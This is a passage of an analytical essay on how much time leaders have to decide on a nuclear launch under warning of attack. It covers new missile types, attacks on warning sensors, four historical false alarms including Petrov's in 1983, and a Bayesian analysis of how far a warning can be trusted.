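The estimates for the launch crews differ most. McDonnell Douglas found that the crews needed eleven minutes to receive, decode, check and carry out the order, and called this the "most surprising" delay in the system. The Air Force had once required six minutes, but lengthened the interval so that no crew would try to launch before every other crew was ready. Blair, who was serving in a launch centre soon afterwards, told the National Security Archive that the company was wrong and that crews needed three minutes at most. By 2018 he put it at little more than one minute.

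After launch, the missile still has to get clear of the attack. *The U.S. ICBM Force* (Builder, Kephart and Laupa, 1975) lists the burn times of the Minuteman III's three stages, which add up to 173 seconds. McDonnell Douglas considered a Minuteman vulnerable throughout its powered flight, but thought that after about 150 seconds it would be too far away for explosions over the silos to matter.

These figures fit RAND's 1975 estimate that the missiles would reach high altitude about seven minutes after the president's decision. Powered flight takes three of those minutes, which leaves four for the order and the crews. Blair's more recent figures total about five and a half minutes.

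The table combines the faster estimates, in minutes. It assumes that the president answers at once, receives a thirty-second briefing and consults nobody else.

| | ICBM, acting on satellites alone | ICBM, waiting for radar | Submarine missile, ordinary path | Submarine missile, low path |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Time to impact at the start | 30 | 15 | 15 | 10 to 12 |
| Detection and alarm | 3 to 4 | already past | 3 to 4 | 3 to 4 |
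| Assessment | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Briefing | ½ | ½ | ½ | ½ |
| Order, launch and escape | 5½ to 7 | 5½ to 7 | 5½ to 7 | 5½ to 7 |
| **Left for the decision** | **16½ to 19** | **5½ to 7** | **1½ to 4** | **1 at most** |

The biggest difference in the ICBM columns comes from how much evidence a president requires before acting. A president willing to act on satellite data alone would have more than 15 minutes, while one who waits for a radar to confirm the attack would have about six, if the radar does no better than those of the early 1960s. Commander James Martin, a naval officer, had something like the satellite-only case in mind when he told a government advisory committee around the start of 1971 that there were "about 20 minutes in there" for deciding to launch on warning.

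This accounts for much of the spread in the published estimates. In *The Japan Times* in 2017, Blair estimated that the president would have at most ten minutes. A few weeks later, he gave a figure of "six minutes or less" for some high-threat situations. Brown and Lewis, in *Reframing the Nuclear De-alerting Debate*, allow at most twelve minutes. By the table's figures, that would require radar confirmation about twenty minutes before impact. Lewis, in *Is Launch Under Attack Feasible?*, allows two or three minutes at best, which is roughly what remains if the president waits for radar confirmation and the conference takes another three or four minutes to assemble.

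The estimates are also less independent than they look. Jeffrey Lewis is an author of both the highest and the lowest. The twelve-minute figure comes from a 2012 report by Global Zero, a disarmament group that Blair helped to found. None of the estimates is a measurement, and the real timings remain secret.

Chambers and colleagues object to treating the decision as the last step in a sequence. They argue that a president and advisers would go back and forth between the evidence and the options, and that the process need not end in a launch. Some of the steps also overlap. Blair described the Pentagon centre listening to the conference and starting to draft the order before the president had finished choosing. Simply subtracting the time each step takes therefore slightly overstates how much time the president loses. Officers can also gain time by starting the process earlier, but then they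 have less evidence. Blair wrote that they now do this, and that presidents have been told of a possible attack several times while the evidence was still ambiguous.

### A submarine close to shore

A missile from a submarine near the coast travels a much shorter distance. Blair estimated that it would arrive in fifteen minutes. McDonnell Douglas calculated that a missile on a depressed trajectory, which is flatter than usual, could reach the Minuteman silos in ten to twelve minutes.

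The company then asked whether the Minutemen could escape in time, assuming that the president would need no time to decide. With the sensors and procedures of 1971, the first Minuteman could leave about nineteen minutes after the attack began, which was too late to escape. Better satellites and faster crews might cut this to eleven minutes. The only sure remedy it found was to keep Soviet submarines at least 500 miles from the coast, and even then the president would have had to react in under two minutes.

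Even with Blair's correction, the launch would still come too late. If the crews needed three minutes instead of eleven, the first Minuteman could leave after about eleven minutes and would be safe after thirteen or fourteen, but a submarine missile on a low path would already have arrived.

In the 1970s, however, submarine missiles were not accurate enough to destroy the silos. McDonnell Douglas feared a pindown attack like the one SAC had studied in 1968, with warheads exploding above the silos. The X-rays that do the damage last for microseconds, so the attacker would have had to keep setting off explosions, in some places two every fifty seconds, until the Soviet ICBMs landed. The company estimated that keeping this up for twenty minutes would take about 600 missiles on submarines within 100 miles of the American coast. Because such an attack would have been so demanding, the submarine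 columns of the table are a worst case for the silos. In practice, leaders would probably have had until the ICBMs arrived to launch the missiles in them.

The problem is worse for Russian silos because the American Trident II submarine missile, in service since 1990, is accurate enough to attack them directly. A Russian leader who wants to save the silo missiles therefore cannot count on thirty minutes.

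### The president's own deadline

The president's time to order a launch can end when warheads hit the silos or when one kills the president. Washington is near the sea and the Minuteman fields are deep inland, so if an enemy fired from submarines and ICBM bases at the same moment, a warhead could reach Washington twenty minutes before the first one reached a silo in Montana. An attack on the silos alone would leave the president alive and in contact with the forces.

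For this second deadline, the order only has to leave the president and reach the forces before the warhead lands. The crews can carry it out afterwards, so the time needed for launch and escape doesn't count. But the warhead's flight may be so short that this hardly helps.

Winnefeld (2019), a retired admiral who once commanded NORAD, gives a practical reason for a president to fear decapitation. *A Commonsense Policy for Avoiding a Disastrous Nuclear Decision* warns that if the president dies before acting, "getting an executable decision from a successor will be very difficult". Pentagon analysts raised the same problem in 1978.

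The president might also survive but lose contact with the forces. The Office of Technology Assessment warned that landlines, fixed command centres and large radio stations might not survive a first attack, which would leave mainly aircraft and satellites to carry orders. An attacker could do some of this damage by exploding a nuclear weapon above the atmosphere. The explosion would produce an electromagnetic pulse, a sudden electric field of up to 50,000 volts per metre over large parts of the country, which can wreck unprotected electronics. Hart and Goldwater concluded that submarine missiles could destroy many of the ground sensors and command posts early in an attack. The warning system would be fully usable only for the short time before that.

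The Pentagon's 1981 study, which rated the chance of a successful launch under attack as extremely low, gave the shortest deadline. In one of its scenarios, the attacks on command and communications came only 3.5 minutes after the first submarine missile broke the surface. The analysts found that "no combination of systems and procedure was fast enough" to assess the warning, decide and send the order in that time.

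The test was demanding. A missile on an ordinary path covers only about 130 miles in three and a half minutes, so the analysts must have assumed a submarine very close to its target, a flatter path or an explosion high overhead. Still, faster crews could not solve the problem, because the alarm alone takes about three and a half minutes to reach a command centre, and even a president who decided instantly would have no time left.

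### Low trajectories, Pershing II and the new intermediate-range missiles

New weapons can shorten decision time. Some arrive sooner. Others are harder to detect or conceal their target until late in the flight, so officers need longer to work out what is happening.

The main advantage of firing a submarine missile on a low trajectory is that it arrives sooner. It also rises above a radar's horizon later than a missile on an ordinary path, although satellites can still detect its burning engine. Flying low reduces the missile's range or payload, and usually its accuracy, so it is better suited to attacking a city, an airfield or a command post than a hardened silo.

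The American Pershing II was the most controversial missile with a shorter flight time. The US Army began deploying it in West Germany in late 1983, and the National Security Archive lists a *New York Times* report from that December headlined "Pershings Stir Accidental War Fears". On an ordinary trajectory, the missile would have taken about eleven minutes to fly its full range of 1,100 miles. Critics often gave a figure of six to eight minutes, which applies to nearer targets or a flatter path. The Soviet Union would also have detected the missile late, first by radar, because its warning satellites watched the missile fields in the United States and not West Germany.

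How much this mattered to Soviet leaders depended on whether the Pershing II could reach Moscow, about 1,250 miles from its bases. American officials said it could not, while Soviet officials put its range at about 1,550 miles. If the Americans were right, the missile threatened command posts in the western Soviet Union but did not shorten the time leaders in the Kremlin had to decide. A Soviet planner who did not trust the American range figure had reason to assume the missile could reach Moscow. The 108 missiles were far too few to destroy the Soviet Union's well over a thousand silos, but they were accurate enough to seriously threaten its command system.

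Short distances already troubled NATO around 1960, when General Lauris Norstad, its supreme commander in Europe, wanted a missile force "ready to react two to five minutes after warning". Gerard Smith, then a planner at the State Department, asked why a force meant to survive an attack needed to react instantly.

In 1987 the United States and the Soviet Union banned ground-launched missiles with ranges between about 300 and 3,400 miles. The treaty ended in August 2019, and such missiles have been returning to Europe and Asia. Russia fired a new one, the Oreshnik, at the Ukrainian city of Dnipro in November 2024. In August 2025 Russia dropped its self-imposed limits on deploying these missiles, and in December it announced that the Oreshnik was on duty in Belarus. A ballistic missile takes about eight minutes to travel 600 miles, roughly the distance from Minsk to Berlin.

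These missiles do not shorten the American president's half hour. They do shorten the time for European leaders, but Britain and France keep no missiles in silos, so for them only the leader's own deadline comes sooner. Russia does have silos, and it has revived Moscow's old complaint about the Pershing missiles. When Washington and Berlin announced plans in July 2024 to station long-range American missiles in Germany, Putin said they would need about ten minutes to reach targets in Russia. The planned missiles would carry conventional warheads, but a Russian officer could not confirm that from radar.

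Uncertainty about warheads is even greater in Asia. China's DF-26 can carry either a nuclear or a conventional warhead, and takes about eighteen minutes to fly 2,500 miles. An American officer who sees one heading for Guam can estimate where it will land but can't tell which kind of warhead it carries. China faces a different problem with the Typhon launcher that the US Army brought to the Philippines in April 2024, because it can fire the Tomahawk cruise missile, which is slow but hard to detect.

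### Are hypersonic weapons faster?

"Hypersonic" means faster than five times the speed of sound. Intercontinental ballistic missile warheads have flown that fast since the 1950s, at around 16,000 miles an hour. Most of the new weapons called hypersonic are gliders. A rocket accelerates the glider to high speed and releases it, and the glider can then steer as it flies through the upper atmosphere.

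A glider is not generally quicker than a ballistic missile over the same distance. Its path is shorter because it doesn't climb 800 miles into space, but the air slows it all the way. The standard equations for gliding flight show that these effects nearly cancel out. A glider that starts at 15,700 miles an hour and slows to 4,500 near its target averages about 11,400 over the ground, compared with about 11,600 for a ballistic warhead flying 6,200 miles. A ballistic missile on a low trajectory can arrive sooner than either.

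A glider needs a large rocket to reach intercontinental range, and warning satellites detect that rocket's exhaust as they would any other's. The time between launch and the first alarm is therefore the same as for a ballistic missile.

A glider delays detection by radar, the second sensor after satellites. A ballistic warhead near the top of its path is so high that a radar can detect it from more than 2,000 miles away, about twelve minutes before it arrives. A glider thirty miles up stays below the horizon until it is about 500 miles from the radar. By then it is perhaps five minutes from a target beside the radar, and it may have steered around radars placed further forward. The president still has the time shown in the table for acting on satellite warning alone, but no time to wait for the better evidence that radar would provide.

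A glider's target is also hard to predict, because a glider can turn. A radar track shows where a ballistic warhead will land, but it is a poor guide to where a glider will. For much of a glider's flight, officers could say only that it was heading somewhere within a large area, which might contain both Washington and a naval base.

Russia has had a small number of nuclear-armed Avangard gliders on ICBMs since December 2019. They are too few to threaten the whole American silo force, and the United States already could not shoot down a large Russian ballistic missile attack. The gliders therefore affect decision time mostly through the leader's deadline. New satellites may reduce that effect. In 2019 Chambers and colleagues thought reliable detection and tracking of such weapons was many years away, and in February 2024 the United States launched its first prototype satellites designed to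 follow gliders after their engines burn out.

### Cruise missiles

Cruise missiles may leave a leader the least time, even though they are the slowest weapons discussed here. Most fly at around 550 miles an hour, about as fast as an airliner, and would take about two hours to travel 1,000 miles. But they have no large rocket exhaust for a satellite to detect, and they fly so low that a ground-level radar detects them only when they are about 16 miles away, less than two minutes before impact. A radar on an aircraft or a balloon can detect them from much further away, but only if it is in the right place at the right time.

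Chambers and colleagues thought the most worrying threat to decision time was a cruise missile or glider aimed at the leaders in Washington. They noted that existing radars and satellites were badly placed to detect either. The United States briefly had some ability to detect low-flying missiles with JLENS, a radar carried by tethered balloons, but it suspended the programme in 2015.

Undetected cruise missiles threaten the president far more than the silos. A submarine might get a few of them to Washington unseen. Destroying 400 hardened silos would take hundreds, and they would very likely be detected because they would have to fly over the middle of the country for an hour or more.

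The value of better sensors also depends on this distinction. Chambers and colleagues point out that flight time sets the limit in a massive missile attack, so even perfect detection would add only seconds or minutes. When the target is the president, those minutes might be enough to leave the building. A president who expected to survive would feel less pressure to give the order immediately.

### Attacks on the sensors

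An attacker can also shorten the decision time without faster missiles, by blinding the satellites that give the first warning. The defender would then have to rely on radar, which by the table's figures would cut an American president's time from more than 15 minutes to about six. Destroying the radars instead would not shorten the time, but the defender would lose radar confirmation of the satellite warning.

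Chambers and colleagues think Russia would be most likely to attempt a disarming strike late in a war. They expect the sensors to be in poor condition by then, because cyberattacks and conventional weapons might already have damaged satellites and radars. Most descriptions of the half hour, including the sum above, assume a peacetime system in which everything works.

Falcone and colleagues add the possibility of spoofing, the insertion of false data into a warning system, either to simulate missiles that don't exist or to hide real ones. A terrorist group might fake an attack to start a war between others. A major nuclear power would have more reason to hide its missiles, since every minute they went undetected would give the other side less time to decide.

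In May 2024 Ukrainian drones struck a Russian early-warning radar at Armavir, near the Black Sea, and another drone reached the area of a similar radar near Orsk, on the border with Kazakhstan. Ukraine has no nuclear weapons and was not preparing a nuclear strike, but a damaged radar leaves a gap in warning coverage regardless of who damaged it. Russia has long depended heavily on its radars because its satellite coverage is thin.

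An attack on sensors has a drawback for the attacker because the victim notices it. A leader whose warning satellites fail in the middle of a crisis has reason to suspect that something worse is coming, and can disperse bombers, send submarines to sea or leave the capital before any missile flies. But a fault, a solar storm or a conventional battle unrelated to nuclear weapons could cause the same failure, and the leader would have to judge the cause with fewer working sensors.

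## False alarms and what stopped them

A warning system can also show an attack that nobody has launched. Enough is public about four cases to compare them: a simulated attack that appeared on live American screens in November 1979, a faulty chip that produced false missile warnings in June 1980, a Soviet satellite alarm in September 1983, and a Norwegian research rocket that alarmed Russian radar crews in January 1995. None of them led to a launch, but how reassuring that is depends on what stopped them and how much else would have had to go wrong for a launch to happen.

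### November 1979: a test attack on live screens

On the morning of 9 November 1979, the displays at NORAD showed a massive Soviet attack, with 1,400 missiles according to the National Security Archive. The same picture appeared at SAC in Nebraska, at the Pentagon's command centre and at a backup centre in Maryland. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *A Nuclear False Alarm that Looked Exactly Like the Real Thing* explains that the operators had dealt with false warnings before, but this one had the pattern of an all-out strike on command centres, bombers and silos. NORAD had been testing new computers with a simulation designed to look like a real attack, and the simulation had got into the live system.

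The test data ran for three minutes. According to the Air Force Historical Foundation's *November 9, 1979*, NORAD took eight minutes from the first appearance of the data to report that it was confident no attack was under way. Defense Secretary Harold Brown reported to President Carter that officers had judged the warning false in less than six minutes. Odom (1979) passed Brown's report on to Brzezinski in *NORAD False Alarm*. The display included more than 200 missiles from submarines. If those had been real, even six minutes of assessment would have left the president almost no time to decide.

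The alarm led to a threat assessment conference, the second of three levels of emergency conference, which brought in senior people such as the chairman of the Joint Chiefs but not the president. Ten fighters and the president's emergency command aircraft took off, but neither the president nor the defense secretary was on board the command aircraft.

Accounts differ on whether the nuclear forces went on higher alert. The Union of Concerned Scientists writes that missile crews went on heightened alert and bomber crews went to their planes, and Kimball (2019), writing for the Arms Control Association, says both forces were on "full alert". Brown told Carter that nobody had activated any nuclear-armed aircraft or ordered a higher alert for any nuclear force. Brown was defending his own department, but he had the records and wrote to the president within two weeks of the event, so his version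 deserves more weight.

Officers at SAC and the Pentagon noticed within a minute that something was wrong, because some sensors sent data directly to them as well as through NORAD. The warning satellites were working normally and had detected no launches. The radars were also working and had detected no missiles coming over the horizon.

It is not clear what caused the false alarm, although newspapers reported that somebody had loaded the wrong tape. In early 1980 NORAD's commander, General James Hartinger, wrote to the Air Force chief of staff that four months of tests had failed to reproduce the fault. In the letter, which the National Security Archive has published, he left open whether a person, a computer or both had been to blame. NORAD stopped its staff from connecting the test computer to the main system without advance warning. It also built a separate test centre, which cost $16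 million according to *NORAD's Missile Warning System* (1981), a report by Congress's auditors, the GAO.

The Soviet leader Leonid Brezhnev sent Carter a secret protest on 14 November. He was especially troubled by press reports that nobody had told the president or the defense secretary about the alarm. Odom, in *Brezhnev Message on the NORAD Alert*, dismissed the protest as the "opening shot in a propaganda campaign". Marshall Shulman, the State Department's adviser on Soviet affairs, took it more seriously. In a note published by the National Security Archive, he wrote that such alerts were not rare and that the complacency about them "disturbs me". He also asked whether Washington would not be concerned if a Soviet false alarm had sent a dozen planes into the air.

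### June 1980: twos in place of zeros

At about 2:26 a.m. on 3 June 1980, SAC's display showed two submarine-launched missiles heading for the United States. Eighteen seconds later it showed more. SAC telephoned NORAD, which had no sign of any launch. SAC's display went blank and then showed land-based missiles. After another pause, the Pentagon's screens showed submarine-launched missiles. Hart and Goldwater found that all the command posts had concluded within minutes that the data were wrong.

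The response nevertheless went on for some time. SAC's duty controller had sent the bomber crews to their aircraft to start the engines. They soon shut the engines down but stayed on board. The president's command aircraft taxied into position and waited. The Pentagon's duty officer called a threat assessment conference, mainly to make sure that everyone knew there was no threat. Under routine procedure, that call led the Pacific commander's airborne command post to prepare for takeoff. It took off after NORAD's commander had confirmed that nothing was coming.

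The alarm may have come close to reaching the president. *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* (National Security Archive, 2012) quotes a story that Robert Gates, a former National Security Council staff member and later defense secretary, heard from Brzezinski. In Gates's telling, Odom woke Brzezinski at three in the morning to report 250 Soviet missiles, then called back to say there were 2,200. Brzezinski was convinced that the United States had to hit back. He was a minute away from telephoning Carter when Odom called a third time to say that the other warning systems showed no launches.

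Gates blames an exercise tape, so the Archive placed the call on 9 November 1979. Kimball dates it to 3 June 1980, which fits better. The November alarm came in mid-morning in Washington, while the June alarm began half an hour before the supposed time of the call. The figure of 2,200 also suggests June, because it contains only twos and zeros, the digits on the faulty displays. But the story is one man's memory of what another man told him, and Hart and Goldwater do not mention it.

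According to the two senators, three things exposed the error: the direct lines from the sensors showed nothing, the displays didn't follow any sequence that a real attack would, and different command posts were receiving reports of very different numbers of missiles.

NORAD then spent three days trying to reproduce the fault. It succeeded on the afternoon of 6 June, and SAC's crews started their engines again. The White House's *Another False Tactical Warning of a Missile Attack* (1980), a memorandum from the same day, records that officers did not escalate this alarm to a threat assessment conference. The GAO auditors later listed it as having reached that level, but the memorandum is probably right, since Hart and Goldwater also leave 6 June off their list.

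Engineers traced the fault to an integrated circuit that cost 46 cents. It sat in a device that only put NORAD's results into messages for the other command posts. NORAD sent these messages constantly to check that the lines were working. They used the same format as an attack report, with zeros where the number of missiles would go. The chip randomly replaced some of the zeros with twos. Nobody at NORAD could see this, because the command post had no display of what it was sending out.

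The design of the messages therefore contributed as much as the chip to the false alarm. NORAD removed missile counts from its line-check messages, added a display of outgoing messages, and wrote software to compare each message with the data behind it. No warning could now go out until NORAD's commander released it. Under most conditions, SAC's duty officer was to compare NORAD's data with the sensors' own data before alerting the bombers. Brown told Carter that NORAD could not get the chip to fail again.

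Odom wanted to go further. In *Missile Attack Warning System Deficiencies*, he told Brzezinski that the Joint Chiefs and SAC could not be left to investigate themselves. He also wanted the United States to be able to ride out a very large attack and respond at a time of its choosing, "not in the five or ten minutes provided by NORAD".

### September 1983: Petrov and the satellites

The Soviet alarm came at a much more dangerous time. From 1981 the KGB's "main objective" was to avoid missing Western preparations for a nuclear strike, according to a speech by its chairman, Yuri Andropov (National Security Archive, 2018). By 1983 Andropov led the Soviet Union, and some Soviet officials feared that NATO would use its autumn exercises as cover for a first strike. On 1 September a Soviet fighter shot down a Korean airliner, killing all 269 people on board.

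Shortly after midnight on 26 September, Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov was on duty at Serpukhov-15, a bunker south of Moscow that received data from the warning satellites. An alarm sounded, and the system showed a missile launch from the United States, then more. Sweeney (2022), in *Alert showed 5 US nukes inbound*, gives a total of five, citing a 1999 *Washington Post* report. Petrov recalled that the computer gave the warning its highest reliability rating.

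American warning satellites look down at the Earth, so they have to pick out a rocket's exhaust against sunlit land, sea and cloud. Soviet designers avoided this difficulty by putting their satellites in elongated orbits that gave them a view of the American missile fields near the edge of the Earth's disc. A rising missile would then appear against the black of space.

This arrangement is vulnerable to sunlight reflecting off high clouds into the sensor at a shallow angle. It was night in Moscow but afternoon over the missile fields, a few days after the equinox. According to the accepted explanation, the Sun, the clouds and the satellite had lined up, and the software classified the bright reflections as rocket exhaust. The system's designers had been proud that computers did this job instead of people. The network had entered full service only the year before.

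Petrov had few ways to check the alarm. Some of his colleagues watched the satellite's picture by eye and saw no missiles. He could also ask whether the radars had detected anything, but a radar in the Soviet Union could not detect a missile from the American interior until many minutes after launch. The lack of a radar detection was therefore weak evidence of a false alarm at first, and it became stronger the longer he waited.

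He reported a false alarm anyway, within about five minutes by most accounts, and later gave several reasons. He had learned to expect an American attack with hundreds of missiles, and he thought nobody would start a nuclear war with five. No other source had confirmed the attack, and he distrusted the new system, which he thought had gone into service too early. He also spoke of a gut feeling and of odds no better than fifty-fifty. He said he became sure only after more than twenty minutes had passed and nothing had happened.

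His argument about numbers was good. Five warheads could not have disarmed the Soviet Union, and a small attack meant to kill its leaders would hardly have used missiles that took half an hour to arrive when missiles from submarines could arrive much sooner. The argument did less to rule out an accidental or unauthorized launch, but the sensible response to that would also have been to wait.

The computer sent the alarm up the chain of command automatically, and Petrov reported by telephone that he judged it false. Readers often imagine instead that he held back a warning that would otherwise have gone to the Kremlin. NTI's *The Man Who Saved the World* presents the popular version, in which his decision may have prevented an all-out nuclear war.

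The headquarters of the warning forces, the headquarters of the air defence forces and the General Staff were all above Petrov's bunker in the chain of command, and there may have been other levels. Podvig is certain that somebody at one of these levels would have recognized the error. He thinks the worst plausible outcome was a preliminary command to ready the forces, since the leaders would still have waited for nuclear explosions on their territory. If Blair is right that launch on warning had a larger place in Soviet strategy, the margin of safety was smaller. *The feat of lieutenant colonel Petrov* (2020), published by the Russian institute PIR Center, asks in its subtitle whether the story is fact or fiction, and notes how popular it has been in the Western media since 1993.

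Podvig's account is more convincing about what would have followed, because it sets out the steps between an alarm and a launch, which the popular version leaves out. But he is too confident that someone else would have caught the error. Officers higher up would have had the same satellite data and the same wait for the radars, but they knew less than Petrov about the system's faults. Podvig accepts that nobody knows what would have happened if Petrov had kept quiet or confirmed the attack. A preliminary command would also have been risky, because it would have removed the physical block on launching when some of the people in charge expected an American attack.

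Petrov is not the only source for the alarm. General Yuri Votintsev, who commanded the missile-warning and missile-defence forces, described it in the 1990s. A semi-official Russian history mentions a serious false alarm in 1983, which it places in July, and a "stern conversation" about it between the defence minister and the system's chief designer. But almost everything known about what Petrov was thinking, how unsure he was and what happened in the bunker during those minutes comes from interviews he gave years later. There is no particular reason to doubt him, and he did not claim to have saved the world, but his reasoning may have been less orderly during the alarm than in his later accounts.

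The Soviet Union later added satellites in geostationary orbit, which stay above one point on the equator. They view the missile fields from a different angle, so the same reflection is unlikely to cause false alarms in both kinds of satellite at once.

### January 1995: a real rocket

On 25 January 1995, scientists launched a four-stage Black Brant XII rocket from Andøya, an island off northern Norway, to study the northern lights. It climbed to about 900 miles. To a Russian radar crew, it resembled a missile from an American submarine. Even a single missile was worrying, because Russian officers had long feared that an attack might begin with one warhead exploding high overhead to blind the radars with an electromagnetic pulse before the main strike.

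The rocket flew for about 24 minutes, and the Russians needed perhaps the first eight or ten to conclude that it was heading away from their territory. By then, according to Kimball, the alarm had activated President Boris Yeltsin's nuclear command system, which includes the briefcase that links the president to the General Staff. No other false alarm is publicly known to have done this.

The radar data were correct, so there was no malfunction to find, and the crews had to follow the rocket until its path ruled out an attack. Norway had told Russia and other countries about the launch weeks earlier, but the message never reached the radar crews. The governments involved later tightened the procedures for passing on such notices.

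It is hard to tell how alarmed Russian leaders were, because much of the evidence comes from Yeltsin, who announced the next day that he had used his "black suitcase" for the first time. He was fighting an unpopular war in Chechnya and had an obvious interest in appearing to be in command. His statement is reasonable evidence that the briefcase was switched on, but it does little to show that anyone came close to ordering a launch.

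### What caught each error

| | Other sensors | Context | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| **November 1979** | Decisive: satellites and radars showed nothing | Calm politics, but a realistic attack pattern | Doubts within a minute, a verdict in six to eight |
| **June 1980** | Decisive: direct lines showed nothing | The numbers made no sense and did not match | A few minutes |
| **September 1983** | Radars could not yet help when Petrov reported | Decisive: far too few missiles | Radar silence later confirmed his judgement |
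| **January 1995** | No help: the rocket was real | No crisis, but one missile fitted a feared plan | Decisive: the path led away from Russia |

In the American false alarms of 1979 and 1980, every sensor worked correctly, and the errors arose between the sensors and the screens. Officers caught them because the raw data also reached the command posts by a second route. If NORAD's computers had been the only route, a president could have seen a missile attack on the screens while the satellites and radars detected none. People often credit the two-sensor rule with catching these errors, but that rule guards against false readings from a sensor.

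An incident five weeks before the November alarm was closer to what the rule is for. On 3 October 1979 a West Coast radar indicated with high confidence that a submarine missile would land 150 nautical miles off Oregon. The object was an old rocket body falling out of orbit. Odom (1979) wrote in *SIOP Changes and Tactical Warning* that the Pentagon's duty officer considered calling in Brzezinski, Brown and the chairman of the Joint Chiefs, but held back because no second radar had confirmed the track and the predicted time of impact was passing. Odom, who was listening on the line, found it "chilling" to wonder how to use the remaining four or five minutes.

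Context is a less dependable check, because similar evidence can suggest either a false alarm or a real attack. The small number of missiles reassured Petrov, but a single rocket alarmed the Russians in 1995. Both reactions made sense given where the missiles seemed to come from. The political situation also made it easier for the Americans to recognise a false alarm than it was for Petrov. Relations with Moscow were poor in November 1979 and June 1980, but nobody in Washington expected an attack on the days of the alarms, whereas Petrov's superiors had spent two years looking for signs of one.

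Time helped in every case, because a false alarm becomes apparent when no missiles arrive. Of the three checks, only time works against every kind of error, and a policy of launching on warning removes it.

### Good safeguards or good luck

Hart and Goldwater concluded that people had corrected the electronic failures behind the June alarms, and that the alarms had in no way brought the United States close to nuclear war. Brown told Carter much the same after both episodes. In 1979 he praised a design that "places human judgment in a position to override computer mistakes". In June 1980 he warned that there would be more false alerts, but he wrote in a memorandum quoted by Time magazine that he saw "no chance" of an irretrievable action based on ambiguous computer data.

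Bruno Tertrais, the French analyst who worked with Lewis to compare nuclear command systems, extended the argument to the whole nuclear age in a 2017 review of known close calls. He credited prudence and well-designed controls, more than luck, for the fact that none had ended in a nuclear strike. Chambers and colleagues acknowledge the danger of a launch on false warning but still recommend keeping the ability to launch promptly. They would reduce the risk by preparing the president's advisers better and making forces and communications harder to destroy. They also point out that bad decisions can come from groupthink, information overload and faulty assumptions as well as haste, and that more time would not necessarily fix those other problems.

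The American record supports this view. Several command posts checked the data independently and reached the right answer within minutes. They never needed the highest level of conference, which nobody had ever called as of October 1980, according to Hart and Goldwater. The alarms frightened the people on duty, but they were not near launches because they stopped two or three steps short of one.

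Scott Sagan, a Stanford political scientist who studied accidents in the nuclear forces, thinks this gives the safeguards too much credit. According to the National Security Archive's summary of his objections, nervous officers might have launched the bombers or done worse if the same alarms had coincided with a Soviet missile test or a serious crisis. He also argues that officials learned less than they should have because they preferred blaming a cheap chip or a wrong tape to admitting that they had designed parts of the system badly.

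The chip failure could plausibly have coincided with a missile test. On 15 March 1980, eleven weeks before the chip failed, a Soviet submarine exercise near the Kuril Islands included four missile launches. The early track of one was consistent with an impact in the United States, and officers called a threat assessment conference. If the chip had failed during those minutes, the direct lines from the sensors would have shown real missiles. The officers might still have noticed that four launches did not match a display of 200, but they would have lost the simplest and quickest proof that the display was wrong.

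The evidence on whether people learned from false alarms is mixed. After the November 1979 false alarm, Brown assured Carter that the same failure could not happen again. It did not, but seven months later a different fault put nonexistent missiles on the screens. The response had improved by then, since no fighters took off and the president's aircraft stayed on the ground. Bomber crews still started their engines on 3 June, and again on 6 June, when NORAD was trying to reproduce the error.

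Blair's objection concerns alarms that get past the officers. He argued that the old safeguard of waiting until an attack was confirmed grew weaker once planners had added a launch-under-attack option to the war plan. They added it on 1 October 1979, so it was in place during both American alarms. Podvig's reassuring account of 1983 supports Blair's argument. The Soviet Union, if it was safe from its satellites' mistake, was safe chiefly because its leaders meant to wait for explosions, and a state that plans to launch before the first impact does not have that protection.

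The four cases also can't establish how reliable the safeguards are. If the safeguards failed in one of every ten serious alarms, a terrifying rate, the chance of getting through four alarms unharmed would still be about 66 percent (0.9⁴). A clean record over four alarms is therefore the most likely result even with quite bad safeguards. The way each American error was discovered does support the optimists, because several checks worked and others were still in reserve. The 1983 case is less reassuring, because the first check was one officer's judgement, made before the radars could help.

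The precautions one country takes during a false alarm can be visible to the other. In 1980 reporters asked Pentagon officials whether Soviet duty officers might see American forces going on alert and respond in kind, with each side's warning system then reacting to the other side's precautions. One official would not rule it out and said of the Soviets, "I hope they have as secure a system as we do."

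## How far a warning can be trusted

A warning system can detect nearly every attack and still be wrong almost every time it reports one, because attacks are so rare. No country has ever fired a nuclear missile at another, so every warning of such an attack has been false, and better sensors would only have reduced their number.

### A good sensor and a rare event

Suppose, using invented numbers, that a sensor detects 99 percent of attacks and gives one false alarm a year. Suppose also that the chance of an attack on any given day is one in a million, or on average one attack every 2,740 years or so. Over that time the sensor would probably detect the one real attack, but it would also give about 2,740 false alarms. The chance that any given alarm signals a real attack is therefore about 0.04 percent.

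It is easy to mistake "detects 99 percent of attacks" for "is right 99 percent of the time". The first figure is the chance of an alarm if there is an attack, whereas the officer needs the chance of an attack if there is an alarm. Bayes' rule converts one into the other. In words, the chance of an attack given an alarm is the chance of a true alarm divided by the chance of any alarm, true or false. With *A* for an attack, *W* for a warning and an upright bar for "given":

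*P(A | W) = P(W | A) × P(A) ÷ [P(W | A) × P(A) + P(W | not A) × P(not A)]*

The prior, *P(A)*, is the chance of an attack without taking the alarm into account. Here it is one in a million, *P(W | A)* is 0.99 and *P(W | not A)* is 1/365.

The calculation is shorter with odds. An alarm multiplies the odds of an attack by the detection rate divided by the false-alarm rate, here about 361. An alarm from a second, independent sensor on the same day multiplies them by 361 again. In a crisis the prior probability is higher, say one in a thousand, so the same alarms make an attack much more probable than they would in normal times.

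| | Ordinary day (prior 1 in 1,000,000) | Crisis day (prior 1 in 1,000) |
|---|---|---|
| One alarm | 0.04% | 27% |
| Two alarms, fully independent | 12% | 99% |
| Two alarms, if one false alarm in ten has a cause common to both sensors | 0.35% | 78% |

At 78 percent, a leader who launched would have more than one chance in five of starting a nuclear war over nothing.

A sensor's failure to detect an attack is evidence against one, provided the sensor could have detected it. If one sensor gives an alarm and an equally good one doesn't, the odds of a real attack fall about a hundredfold, and the probability in the crisis example drops from 27 percent to under 0.4 percent. This is why checking other sensors resolved the American alarms of 1979 and 1980 so quickly. It could not help Petrov at first, because radars could not yet have detected the missiles. The pattern of an alarm can also change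 the odds, as the report of five missiles did in Petrov's case.

### Counting false alarms

The 1969 White House note against launch on warning relied partly on figures for false reports. According to the National Security Archive, half of the initial reports from over-the-horizon radar, which bounces radio waves off the upper atmosphere to see beyond the Earth's curve, were false. Nobody was attacking the United States, so the other half must have been reports of other launches, presumably tests, and would also have been wrong as warnings of an attack.

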